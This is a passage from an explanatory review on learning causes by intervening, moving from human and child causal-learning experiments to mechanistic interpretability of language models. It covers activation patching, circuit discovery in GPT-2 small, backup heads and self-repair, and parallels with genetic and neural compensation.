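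People may learn more by intervening than by watching because of timing, rather than because interventions provide better evidence. *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004) reports four further studies of a causal chain. People who intervened again chose the right model more often than people who watched, and two of the studies ruled out better information as the explanation. The last study supported the timing explanation. If something changes just after you act, your action probably caused it. People who intervene know when to look for changes, which helps even if they ignore everything else that makes an intervention informative.

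In *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions* (2003), Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues also found that people learned more when they could intervene, and studied which variable people chose to intervene on. Each person could make only one intervention, on one variable, in a system with little randomness. According to Jiang and Lucas, a model in which people test one favoured hypothesis fitted these choices better than a model in which they try to distinguish between all the possibilities.

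### Confirming and discriminating

Coenen and colleagues compared these two strategies by showing 105 people simulated three-component computer chips, each with two wiring diagrams, one of which was correct. People could turn on a component and see which others came on. Each connection worked 80 per cent of the time. They could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for a correct answer, less ten cents for every test.

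To discriminate between the diagrams, an experimenter intervenes on the component with the highest information gain. Coenen and colleagues use the term *positive testing* for a strategy that tries to confirm one diagram by intervening on the component that should produce the most effects if that diagram is right. Suppose the diagrams are A → B → C and B ← A → C. A positive tester turns on A, but B and C should then come on in either case, so the result hardly distinguishes the diagrams. Turning on B is better, because C can come on only if the first diagram is right.

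Only a weighted mixture of the two strategies explained people's first choices across the 27 pairs of diagrams. The weights varied continuously from person to person rather than dividing people into two groups. Those who gave more weight to information gain identified the correct diagram more often (r = .44). But the researchers calculated that positive testing would lead to the right answer 85 per cent of the time after one test, against 92 per cent for the more informative strategy, so even the positive testers had little reason to change.

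In a second experiment, with 122 people, one group practised on problems where one test chosen by positive testing would lead to the right answer only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for one chosen by information gain. The other group practised on problems where the two strategies worked almost equally well. Both groups then worked on the same set of chips from the first experiment, and the first group chose more discriminating tests. So positive testing seems to be a low-effort habit that people can give up when it works badly, rather than a fixed bias. In the longer version of the work, published in 2015, people relied on it more under time pressure.

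### Forgetting and timing

Real investigators run many tests and have to remember the results. Bramley and colleagues paid people to work out the structure of probabilistic systems by choosing a series of interventions and updating their answer after each one. People could turn variables on, hold them off, or turn some on while holding others off. The successful participants chose tests that reduced their uncertainty, rather than those that maximised their expected payment or their chance of being right immediately.

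Those people also forgot much of the evidence from earlier tests. They compensated by preferring structures close to the ones they had already settled on. This helps someone who forgets, because the old opinion summarizes evidence that is otherwise gone, but someone with a perfect memory would be giving old opinions too much weight. The preference can also preserve an early mistake, and people who have forgotten why they believe something will have trouble noticing it.

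In all of these experiments, the system returned to its starting state after each test. Gong and colleagues argue that everyday life rarely works like that. If your puppy is excited this evening, it may be because of his new food at five or the flowers he smelled on his walk at six, and you can't return him to his earlier state to test each cause. A better approach is to vary the time between the meal and the walk.

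Their participants worked with devices that ran continuously. Turning on a component could set off others after a delay that averaged a second and a half and was steady in some devices and erratic in others. Some devices had loops, so a component could set itself off again. Participants could also block a component temporarily. Turning on a component perturbs the system but leaves the component's usual causes in place, so it isn't an intervention in Pearl's sense, though blocking comes closer.

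Acting often in such a system produces a lot of evidence but makes it hard to tell which event caused which. Even a few events close together may have a dozen possible causal sequences. Across two experiments, people's accuracy depended both on how informative their evidence was and on how complicated it was to interpret. They chose when and where to act to balance information against complexity. A perfect reasoner would consider only the information, but someone who expects to get confused does well to wait for the effects of one test to die down before starting the next.

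### Children's experiments

Children can learn from interventions before they can plan them well. In *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions*, Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour (2007) built a toy with two gears and a switch. When the switch was on, both gears spun at the same moment, so timing could not show how they were connected. Gear A might drive gear B, B might drive A, each might run by itself, or each might need the other. The experimenter removed each gear in turn and switched on the toy to see whether the remaining gear spun.

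Groups of children with an average age of under five chose among three pictures of how the toy worked. Between 55 and 60 per cent chose correctly on both trials, compared with about 11 per cent expected from guessing. In a control group, the experimenter turned the toy so that the children couldn't see the switch. A gear might then have been still because the other gear was missing or because the power was off. These children chose at random. They seem to have understood that they could no longer tell from the evidence how the toy worked, or at least they did not rely on which gear was moving.

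Schulz and colleagues then let 40 children play freely with the toy. Half of the children playing alone tried each gear separately, which is necessary to settle the question, as did 22 of the 28 playing in pairs. But of the 18 children who produced this evidence when one gear was driving the other, only seven picked the right picture, and ten said that each gear ran by itself. When each gear did run by itself, nine out of ten children were right, but this may show only that children prefer that answer when two gears look identical.

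In *Children's use of interventions to learn causal structure*, McCormack, Bramley and colleagues (2016) used a harder problem, because working out each pair of parts separately doesn't always reveal how three parts fit together. Their box had three shapes on top. Spinning A made all three spin at once, either because A drove both others or because it drove one, which drove the third. The 77 children, aged five to eight, each had at least 12 turns at spinning a shape and could use a small stop sign to hold another shape still.

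Spinning A with nothing blocked could not distinguish the possibilities, and the experimenter had already shown the result. The younger children still chose it more than any other test, over a fifth of the time, much like Coenen's positive testers. Only the seven- and eight-year-olds chose informative tests more often than chance. The five- and six-year-olds tended to say that A drove both other shapes regardless of what they had seen, probably because everything moved at once. From about six, children identified the chain more often than chance. Nussenbaum, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Information-Seeking Strategies Change Across Childhood and Adolescence*, found that people keep getting better at choosing tests into adolescence, perhaps because they get better at noticing which earlier tests helped.

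The younger children struggled even though they had enough evidence. On average, the children had seen enough to identify the structure after fewer than three tests. How quickly they reached that point didn't predict whether they identified a chain correctly. The usefulness of their tests over the whole session did predict it, when calculated on the assumption that they forgot about a quarter of what they knew after each test. Because children forget, repeating a test can help them, though it would be a waste for a child with a perfect memory.

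David Sobel and Tamar Kushnir had argued that adults learn better when they choose their own tests. McCormack and colleagues tested whether this is also true of children, using 140 more children. Each saw the same series of tests that a child in the first experiment had chosen. Half carried out the tests as instructed, and half watched the experimenter do them.

| Condition | Correct when the structure was a chain | Correct when A drove both other shapes |
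|---|---|---|
| Chose the tests | 55.7% | 75.7% |
| Carried out another child's tests | 48.6% | 80.0% |
| Watched another child's tests | 45.7% | 65.7% |

None of the differences between the conditions was statistically significant, so choosing one's own tests gave no detectable advantage. With 70 children in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage, and the results for chains point toward one. But the usefulness of the tests predicted success only among the children who chose them. McCormack and colleagues suggest that good tests may come from children who are checking a hypothesis they already have. Another child can see the same results in the same order without having a hypothesis to check.

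## The case for intervening on the parts of a trained network

Most of the difficulties in those experiments disappear when the system is a trained neural network. The network returns to the same state after every run, so one test never affects the next, and the experimenter can store the results instead of remembering them. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies such networks, compares this work with studying a brain. Neuroscientists can record only some neurons, for a limited number of stimuli, and their recordings are noisy. In a network, researchers can record how every neuron responds to millions of inputs, and the neurons are unchanged when they return to them later. They also know the strength of every connection. Two laboratories can study the same network, which is impossible with animals because no two have the same neurons.

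Intervening on a trained network is just as easy, whereas neuroscientists may have to genetically modify a chosen neuron in a living brain to respond to light before they can control it. The essay mentions some early successes. One team removed trees and windows from computer-generated pictures by switching off particular neurons. Another stopped a game-playing program from responding to one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact.

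### Why reading the activations is not enough

Researchers can record everything in a network, and until about 2020 many of them relied on these recordings instead of intervening. They trained *probes*, separate classifiers that predict some property of the input, such as the tense of a verb, from the network's activations. If a probe predicts tense well, the activations contain information about tense.

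A network may not use the information that can be decoded from it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, you might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found the same problem in real networks. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some of the networks, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. In one design, a probe still identified the tense of new sentences 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent when the network had trained on mixed tenses and 50 per cent for guessing. Much of the information about tense came from the ready-made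 word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy in a related test fell to 61 per cent, which was still better than guessing.

A probe therefore answers a question at the lowest of Pearl's three levels, association. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the basic measurement as

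IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

To test a component z, the experimenter runs the network on an input x, where z has activation z₁, then runs x again with z set to z₂. The resulting change in m, some measure of the output, is the component's *indirect effect*. Mueller and colleagues say that this approach became popular in 2020, when Jesse Vig and others used it to score the importance of neurons and attention heads.

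### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest choice for z₂ is an uninformative value, such as zero or the component's average activation over many inputs. Using such a value is called *ablation*, and it shows whether the network needs the component for a task, but not what it needs the component for. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations also carry the information that the text is in English and that it states where something is. If the model fails after an ablation, it could have lost any of this information.

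*Activation patching* solves this by taking z₂ from a second prompt that differs in only one respect:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. See how far the model's scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for each of the other components.

Both prompts are English statements about where a landmark is, so only components that deal with the landmark should matter. To find the components that deal with language, the experimenter could use an Italian sentence about the Colosseum instead.

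Patching can go in either direction. The experimenter can copy a corrupted activation into a clean run to see what breaks the right answer, or copy a clean activation into a corrupted run to see what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these *noising* and *denoising*, and stress that they can give different answers. Suppose that components A and B both feed into C, which determines the output:

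| How C works | Corrupt A alone in a clean run | Restore A alone in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | The right answer disappears | Nothing changes |
| C needs only one of them | Nothing changes | The right answer returns |

If C needs only one of A and B, corrupting either one alone would suggest that neither matters, just as a bottle hit by two rocks at once would still have broken if one rock had missed.

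Restoring an activation can also hide the steps that led to it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and then a neuron responds to the combination. Corrupting either the head or the neuron removes the answer. But restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because its clean activation already reflects what the head did. An experimenter who only restored components one at a time would never find the head.

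### Changing a single connection

Patching a head measures its direct and indirect effects together, because everything after it can respond. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced *path patching* to separate them. To test the connection from one head to another, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on an original prompt and a corrupted one, saving all activations.
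2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head set to its corrupted activation and all other heads held at their original ones. Save what the receiving head would now take in.
3. Run the original prompt once more, giving the receiving head that saved input, and let everything after it respond.

Any change in the output must have come through that connection. Woodward's definition of a contributing cause requires holding the other heads fixed. However, the layers of neurons between the two heads can still change, so "direct" means only that the effect doesn't pass through another head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises the method to state and test which paths matter for a behaviour.

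### Who gets the drink

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure would be to find all the names, discard any that appear twice and output the one that is left.

They measured performance by the *logit difference*, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the average was 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

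The corrupted prompts use the same template with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name appears twice, so there is no obvious answer. The average activations used for ablation also come from these prompts, because every original sentence repeats a name and an average over those sentences would still carry that information.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Path patching from each head to the output showed that three heads in the late layers pushed the output strongly towards the right name. These heads drew most heavily on the word "Mary". To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it drew only on a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words over 95 per cent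 of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The researchers called these three heads the *name movers*.

Next they looked for whatever made the name movers draw on "Mary" rather than "John", then for what influenced those heads in turn. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
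| Induction heads | 4 | Use that information to detect that "John" has appeared before |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Connect the second "John" directly to the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) of the sentence |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they draw on |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the regular name movers are knocked out |

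The S-inhibition heads could work by passing on the name to avoid or the position where that name first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in these heads' outputs from sentences where one or both were reversed. The results roughly fitted a simple formula:

Logit difference = 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 if the original information is intact and −1 if it is reversed. The formula gives 3.30 for an ordinary sentence (measured: 3.55). If only the name is reversed, it gives 1.32 (measured: 1.77), and the model still favours "Mary". If only the position is reversed, it gives −1.32 (measured: −0.99), and the model switches to "John". So these heads mainly pass on a position to avoid, contrary to what the simple procedure suggests. A probe might well have detected both kinds of information, but it would not have shown that position mattered more.

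### How good the explanation was

Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit but left all the banks of neurons in place. The model kept 87 per cent of its original logit difference, but this doesn't show that the circuit's heads are enough on their own, because the model can't do the task without those neurons. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, did about as well on this test, so the test can't show that a circuit is complete.

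They therefore tried a harder test. If the circuit contains everything relevant, removing some of its heads should have the same effect whether or not the rest of the model is working. This held for sets of heads chosen at random. But a deliberate search found sets for which the two results differed by as much as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so the circuit was clearly incomplete.

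Wang and colleagues got better evidence by testing a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model scored the wrong name above the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, but the circuit explains why they work.

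In 2022 this was, as far as its authors knew, the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. GPT-2 small is tiny compared with current models, and researchers now mostly use the task to try out new methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, uses it to study how the model's features differ between successes and failures. The task suits this comparison because the right answer is a single word and GPT-2 small fails often enough, getting 79.7 per cent of that study's prompts right.

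### Searching for circuits automatically

Finding the 26 heads took a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. A person still chooses the behaviour, the paired prompts and the size of the components. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each connection's activation with the one from the corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's predicted probabilities by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit.

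Researchers tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. It kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But the result could depend on the order in which ACDC tested the connections, and it was very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts. On two small networks whose algorithm the researchers knew in advance, ACDC performed poorly when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, but it recovered one of the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

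ACDC is also slow, because it has to run the model again for every connection it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this by estimating what patching would do:

Estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes very slightly. The software used to train networks can calculate the gradients for all connections at once, so the whole estimate takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, however many connections there are.

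The estimate is accurate only if the output changes at a constant rate as the activation changes. Suppose the output rises by 1 when an activation goes from 0 to 1, and then levels off. The estimated effect of raising the activation from 0 to 2 would be 2, but the true effect is 1. Syed and colleagues found errors of this kind in a small model. The estimates were about twice the true effects on average and correlated only weakly with them (R² = 0.27).

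Surprisingly, this method still recovered known circuits better than ACDC did in two out of three tasks. But people had found those circuits by hand, and the researchers acknowledge that they are imperfect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead tests whether circuits can do the task without the rest of the model, comparing ACDC's circuits with same-sized ones from a later gradient method. In models with more than 160 million weights, the gradient method's circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for ACDC's. Gradient methods score each connection separately, so the ones they keep may not join up. The two methods work best together, and Syed and colleagues recommend using gradients to discard most of the connections before running ACDC on the rest.

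Even a working circuit can be too large to interpret. ACDC kept about a third of the 1,324 connections in the smallest model in that 2026 study.

### Current benchmark results

In 2025, researchers released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well circuits of various sizes reproduce a model's behaviour. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the best entries in a contest on this benchmark combined several methods or filtered out components whose effects were unstable.

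*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports newer results, from October 2026, for twelve combinations of model and task. Its method, JuntaLearner, accounts for how components interact. A rival method, MAttr, found smaller circuits that reproduced the behaviour and scored higher on one of the benchmark's measures. But most of that advantage came from circuits that did the task better than the full model, which is a reason to doubt them as explanations of how the model does it. On a measure that penalises any difference from the full model, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of a possible 12 and MAttr scored 1.0. JuntaLearner also beat an exact measurement of each component's indirect effect, so errors in gradient estimates are not the only reason that simpler methods fall short.

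### Steering

Researchers can also intervene on a direction that runs across many neurons. In *steering*, they add a vector v to an activation h while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. One common way to find v is to average the activations on texts with a quality such as politeness and subtract the average on texts that lack it. Another is to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. These directions, called *features*, are often easier to interpret than neurons, which tend to respond to several unrelated things.

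In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the rest of the model responds to the feature in a way that fits its label. Measuring how much the model relies on the feature in ordinary use would instead require suppressing it on ordinary inputs.

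### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used features to propose whole mechanisms. They built a replacement model in which features replace the banks of neurons. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, then discard the weak contributions. This leaves an *attribution graph*, a proposed causal graph for a single answer. Because the replacement only approximates the original model, they test the graph by intervening on the original.

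*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examines the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have learned to associate Dallas with Austin, or it might first identify the state as Texas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to "Austin".

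To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state features would not have produced the capital of California. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step on this prompt. But the researchers estimated that their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

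### Uses in 2026

In large models, the choice of method depends largely on how much computation it requires. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that the computation needed for patching grows in proportion to the number of components, so researchers often use gradients to shortlist components and patch only those. They also describe engineers using the same operations to change models rather than explain them. For example, suppressing certain activations can stop a model from mixing up languages, and skipping redundant parts makes it run faster.

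Researchers have also extended patching to *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Each training example already contains a preferred and a rejected answer, so researchers don't need to invent a corrupted prompt. *reward-lens* (2026) provides software that copies activations between the two answers and measures how much of the preference disappears.

It is still uncertain whether any of this makes AI systems safer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it is not clear whether current methods are adequate for the most serious failures, although many researchers work in the field to make AI safer.

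People also still have to work out what the parts of a circuit do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) observes that software increasingly finds the circuits while people explain them, and offers a benchmark for AI agents that try to explain them. The indirect-object circuit is a poor test for such agents because it is so well known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and refers to published work on them, although it wrongly credits the circuit to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues, who were at Redwood Research and Berkeley.

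## When removing a part changes nothing

If a system behaves the same after a part is removed, the part may have been idle, or something else may have made up for its loss, as the second assassin would have made up for the absence of the first. Much practical work, including automated searches such as ACDC, relies on the first explanation.

### Genes and brains

El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, date the first report of an organism compensating for a knocked-out gene to 1969, in yeast. A clearer case is the zebrafish gene *egfl7*, which is active in the lining of blood vessels. Knocking out the gene changes the DNA so that the fish has no working copy. Knocking it down leaves the DNA unchanged and uses a synthetic molecule, a morpholino, to block the RNA copied from the gene. Rossi and colleagues found that knockout fish had no obvious defects, while knockdown fish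 had severely malformed blood vessels. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* gives a likely reason. Genes of the Emilin family, which also help build the material around cells, became more active in the knockout fish but not in the knockdown fish.

Either group of fish could mislead. The healthy ones suggest that *egfl7* does nothing for blood vessels, while the malformed ones may show only side effects, because morpholinos can be toxic or block other genes. According to *Genotype to Phenotype*, such side effects were long the usual explanation for these mismatches. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* describes a good test, using another zebrafish gene. The researchers gave the morpholino to fish that already lacked a working copy of the gene, so most of any harm had to be a side effect. These fish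 grew longer arteries than treated fish with a working copy, which suggests that much of the harm in ordinary fish came from blocking the gene.

The decay of faulty RNA from the mutated gene seems to trigger the compensation, which would explain why a knockdown doesn't. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* reports that the compensation can also be present in older fish and absent in younger ones. Whether removing a part appears to change nothing can therefore depend on how the experimenter removes it and when they look.

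In brains, compensation can take weeks. Monkeys that lose part of the primary visual cortex at first can't detect spots in the corresponding part of the visual field, but they can after a month or two. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* attributes much of this recovery to the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain. Mohler and Wurtz found that damage to the colliculus alone left detection intact, but damage to both areas left the monkeys completely blind in the part of the visual field that both injuries affected. Someone who had removed only the colliculus would have concluded that it plays no role in detection.

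The speed of removal also matters. In *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, permanently destroying the visual cortex on one side made mice only slightly less accurate, yet mice acted blind two hours after a drug silenced the same area. We would expect this difference if the brain compensates for permanent damage, though sudden silencing can have its own side effects.

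A second removal can even reverse some of the effects of the first. In 1966, Sprague reported that cats with a large injury to the back of the cortex ignored one side of their visual field, and that they partly recovered when he removed the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain. *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect* gives his explanation that the removed colliculus had been suppressing its partner. He was probably wrong about the source of the suppression. According to *Seeing without a Scene*, inactivating only the neurons in the colliculus doesn't produce the recovery, because the suppressing fibres come from elsewhere and only pass through it.

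### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues ran into the same problem in GPT-2 small. Removing all three name mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, although these heads copy the right name to the output. When the researchers repeated their search on the damaged model, they found that other heads now pushed the output towards the right name, and they labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the subject, which is the wrong answer.

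They guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion weights trained without dropout. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time and measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's preferred next word, using 1,209 prompts about facts. In some cases a later attention layer contributed much more than before. Late banks of neurons, which usually lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

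It is odd that training produces this, since nobody removes layers in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that still work without it.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured the *self-repair* of single heads on ordinary text. Self-repair is the head's direct contribution to the score of the right next word, minus the drop in that score when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several families of models, but it was incomplete and erratic. A network might make up for most of a head's contribution on one word and almost none on the next, and sometimes it did better without the head.

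### Does anything switch on?

Part of the effect called "backup" or "self-repair" comes from rescaling, though those words suggest that something detects the damage and steps in. Before a transformer turns its final vector into scores, it divides the vector by a measure of its length. An important head tends to push in the same direction as the rest of the network, so removing it usually shortens the vector. The network then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges the contributions of the remaining parts. Rushing and Nanda think this rescaling may account for 30 per cent of self-repair, without any head or neuron changing what it does.

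Removing a part may also change nothing because something else was already cancelling its effect. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy equation, y = x + f, where x is the part to remove and f is what the rest of the network adds. Suppose x is normally 3 and removal sets it to 0. If f always equals −x, then y is 0 both before the removal (3 − 3) and after it (0 − 0). If f is instead a backup, which is normally 0 but becomes 3 whenever x is missing, then y is 3 both before and after.

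Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like self-repair is really the release of such opposition. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the model's preference for the right answer. They then turned these neurons' signal down in steps, through zero, until it matched the opposite answer. At each step they measured the contributions of 81 directions later in the networks. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal becomes weak enough. Most of the directions instead changed in proportion to the signal:

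Contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the main neurons carry no information about the answer, and −1 when they carry the opposite answer. "Own" is what the direction contributes when λ is 0. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions and negative for 52. Ahmad and colleagues call the directions with negative slopes *counterweights*. A counterweight with an own contribution of 1 and a slope of −3 contributes −2 in the intact model and 1 when the main signal is gone. Its contribution rises by 3 because it no longer opposes the main signal, but the rise looks like repair.

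To test the rule, they fitted a line to three of the steps and used it to predict two in between. The errors were typically within 9 per cent of a direction's range, which is good evidence against a switch, at least for these models. On the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. But they had picked the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words to do with truth and falsity, and their main experiments used only one kind of question, with a one-word answer. Besides, a counterweight that starts to support the right answer once the main signal is gone is then acting as a backup, whatever it was doing before. On either account, the small change in the output understates what the removed part was contributing.

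### Preemption and overdetermination

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that the hard cases for the counterfactual theory of causation also arise when researchers remove parts of networks. On this view, backup heads are a case of preemption. The name movers produce the answer and keep the backups from mattering, but the backups would have produced it if the name movers had been absent. Researchers who remove one head at a time can find the name movers but will miss the backups until they remove the name movers too.

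McGrath and colleagues had already suggested that Halpern's work on actual causes might help identify which part is responsible. Under his definition, we hold the backup at its actual value while changing the suspected cause. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. When they also held the eight backups at their activations from the intact model, so that they could not respond to the removal, it fell by a further 0.57. The name movers were therefore contributing about three times as much as we would infer from removing them alone. The model still favoured the right name on average, so they weren't the only cause of its answer.

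The comparison with preemption works less well for counterweights, which oppose a part's effect and weaken when that part is removed, rather than acting as a backup cause as Billy's rock does.

Mueller's other hard case is overdetermination. Suppose one neuron responds to geographical terms and another to political terms, and either can drive a third neuron, which promotes country names, almost to its maximum. If a text contains both kinds of terms, removing only one of the first two neurons makes almost no difference. With preemption, the investigator can remove the cause already found and look again, but here removing neurons one at a time reveals neither cause, so the investigator doesn't know what to remove first.

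Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a large language model. Contributions in a network usually add up, so removing any one component should have at least a small effect. But researchers often discard components whose effects fall below a threshold, so they can still miss those with small effects. Mueller argues that this could matter even if the method misses only a few components, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the method would then consistently miss those kinds.

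A part can also affect another part without visibly changing the output. An earlier circuit for Pythia 70M, a small language model, included a feature that promotes the next item in a list such as "1, 2, 3", but the circuit had nothing leading into that feature. Mueller repeated the search, measuring the feature's activation instead of the model's answer. The new circuit had features for particular numbers in the first layer. These fed features for sequences of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences.

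### What corrupting and restoring measure

Experimenters can measure how much a part's effect depends on the rest of the network without knowing which other parts are responsible. They do this by patching in both directions, corrupting the part in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted one. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive how the two results are related. Take a component M, and let "the rest" stand for everything that carries information past it. Each can be in its clean state, from the original prompt, or in its corrupted state, from an altered prompt. This gives four runs:

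| Run | The rest | M | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Clean | Clean | Y₁₁ |
| Original prompt, M corrupted | Clean | Corrupted | Y₁₀ |
| Altered prompt, M restored | Corrupted | Clean | Y₀₁ |
| Altered prompt | Corrupted | Corrupted | Y₀₀ |

Restoring M in a corrupted run measures the *pure indirect effect*:

Pure effect = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀

It is "pure" because information from the original prompt can reach the output only through M. Corrupting M in a clean run measures Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ instead. The difference between the two measurements is the *interaction*:

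Interaction = (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀) − (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀)

Moving the pure effect to the other side gives the main result:

Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ = pure effect + interaction

(The pure effect is what Pearl called the natural indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention that gives that name to Y₁₁ − Y₁₀.)

The interaction is the amount by which M's effect changes when the rest of the network also runs on the original prompt. Suppose aspirin and a second drug cure a disease only when taken together. Giving aspirin alone doesn't cure the patient, but taking it away from a patient on both drugs prevents the cure, so the pure effect of aspirin is 0 and the interaction is 1. If either drug is enough, aspirin alone cures the patient, but taking it away from a patient on both doesn't prevent the cure, so the pure effect is 1 and the interaction is −1.

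The researchers measured all of this for GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts from the indirect-object task, where the altered prompts had three unrelated names. Head 9 in layer 9 (L9H9), one of the name movers, had a pure effect of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281:

2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294

Restoring this head in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in a clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked it 12th. The first effect is almost nine times the second, so someone who only removed heads would underestimate what this one can do by itself.

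An induction head, L5H5, had the opposite pattern. Its pure effect was 0.020 and its interaction was 1.062, so the loss from corrupting it was 1.082, the second largest for any head. This head helps detect that a name has appeared twice, so restoring its activation has little effect while the rest of the network is processing a sentence with three different names. Restoration therefore underestimates the importance of heads that depend on other heads, whereas removal does so for heads whose function other heads can perform.

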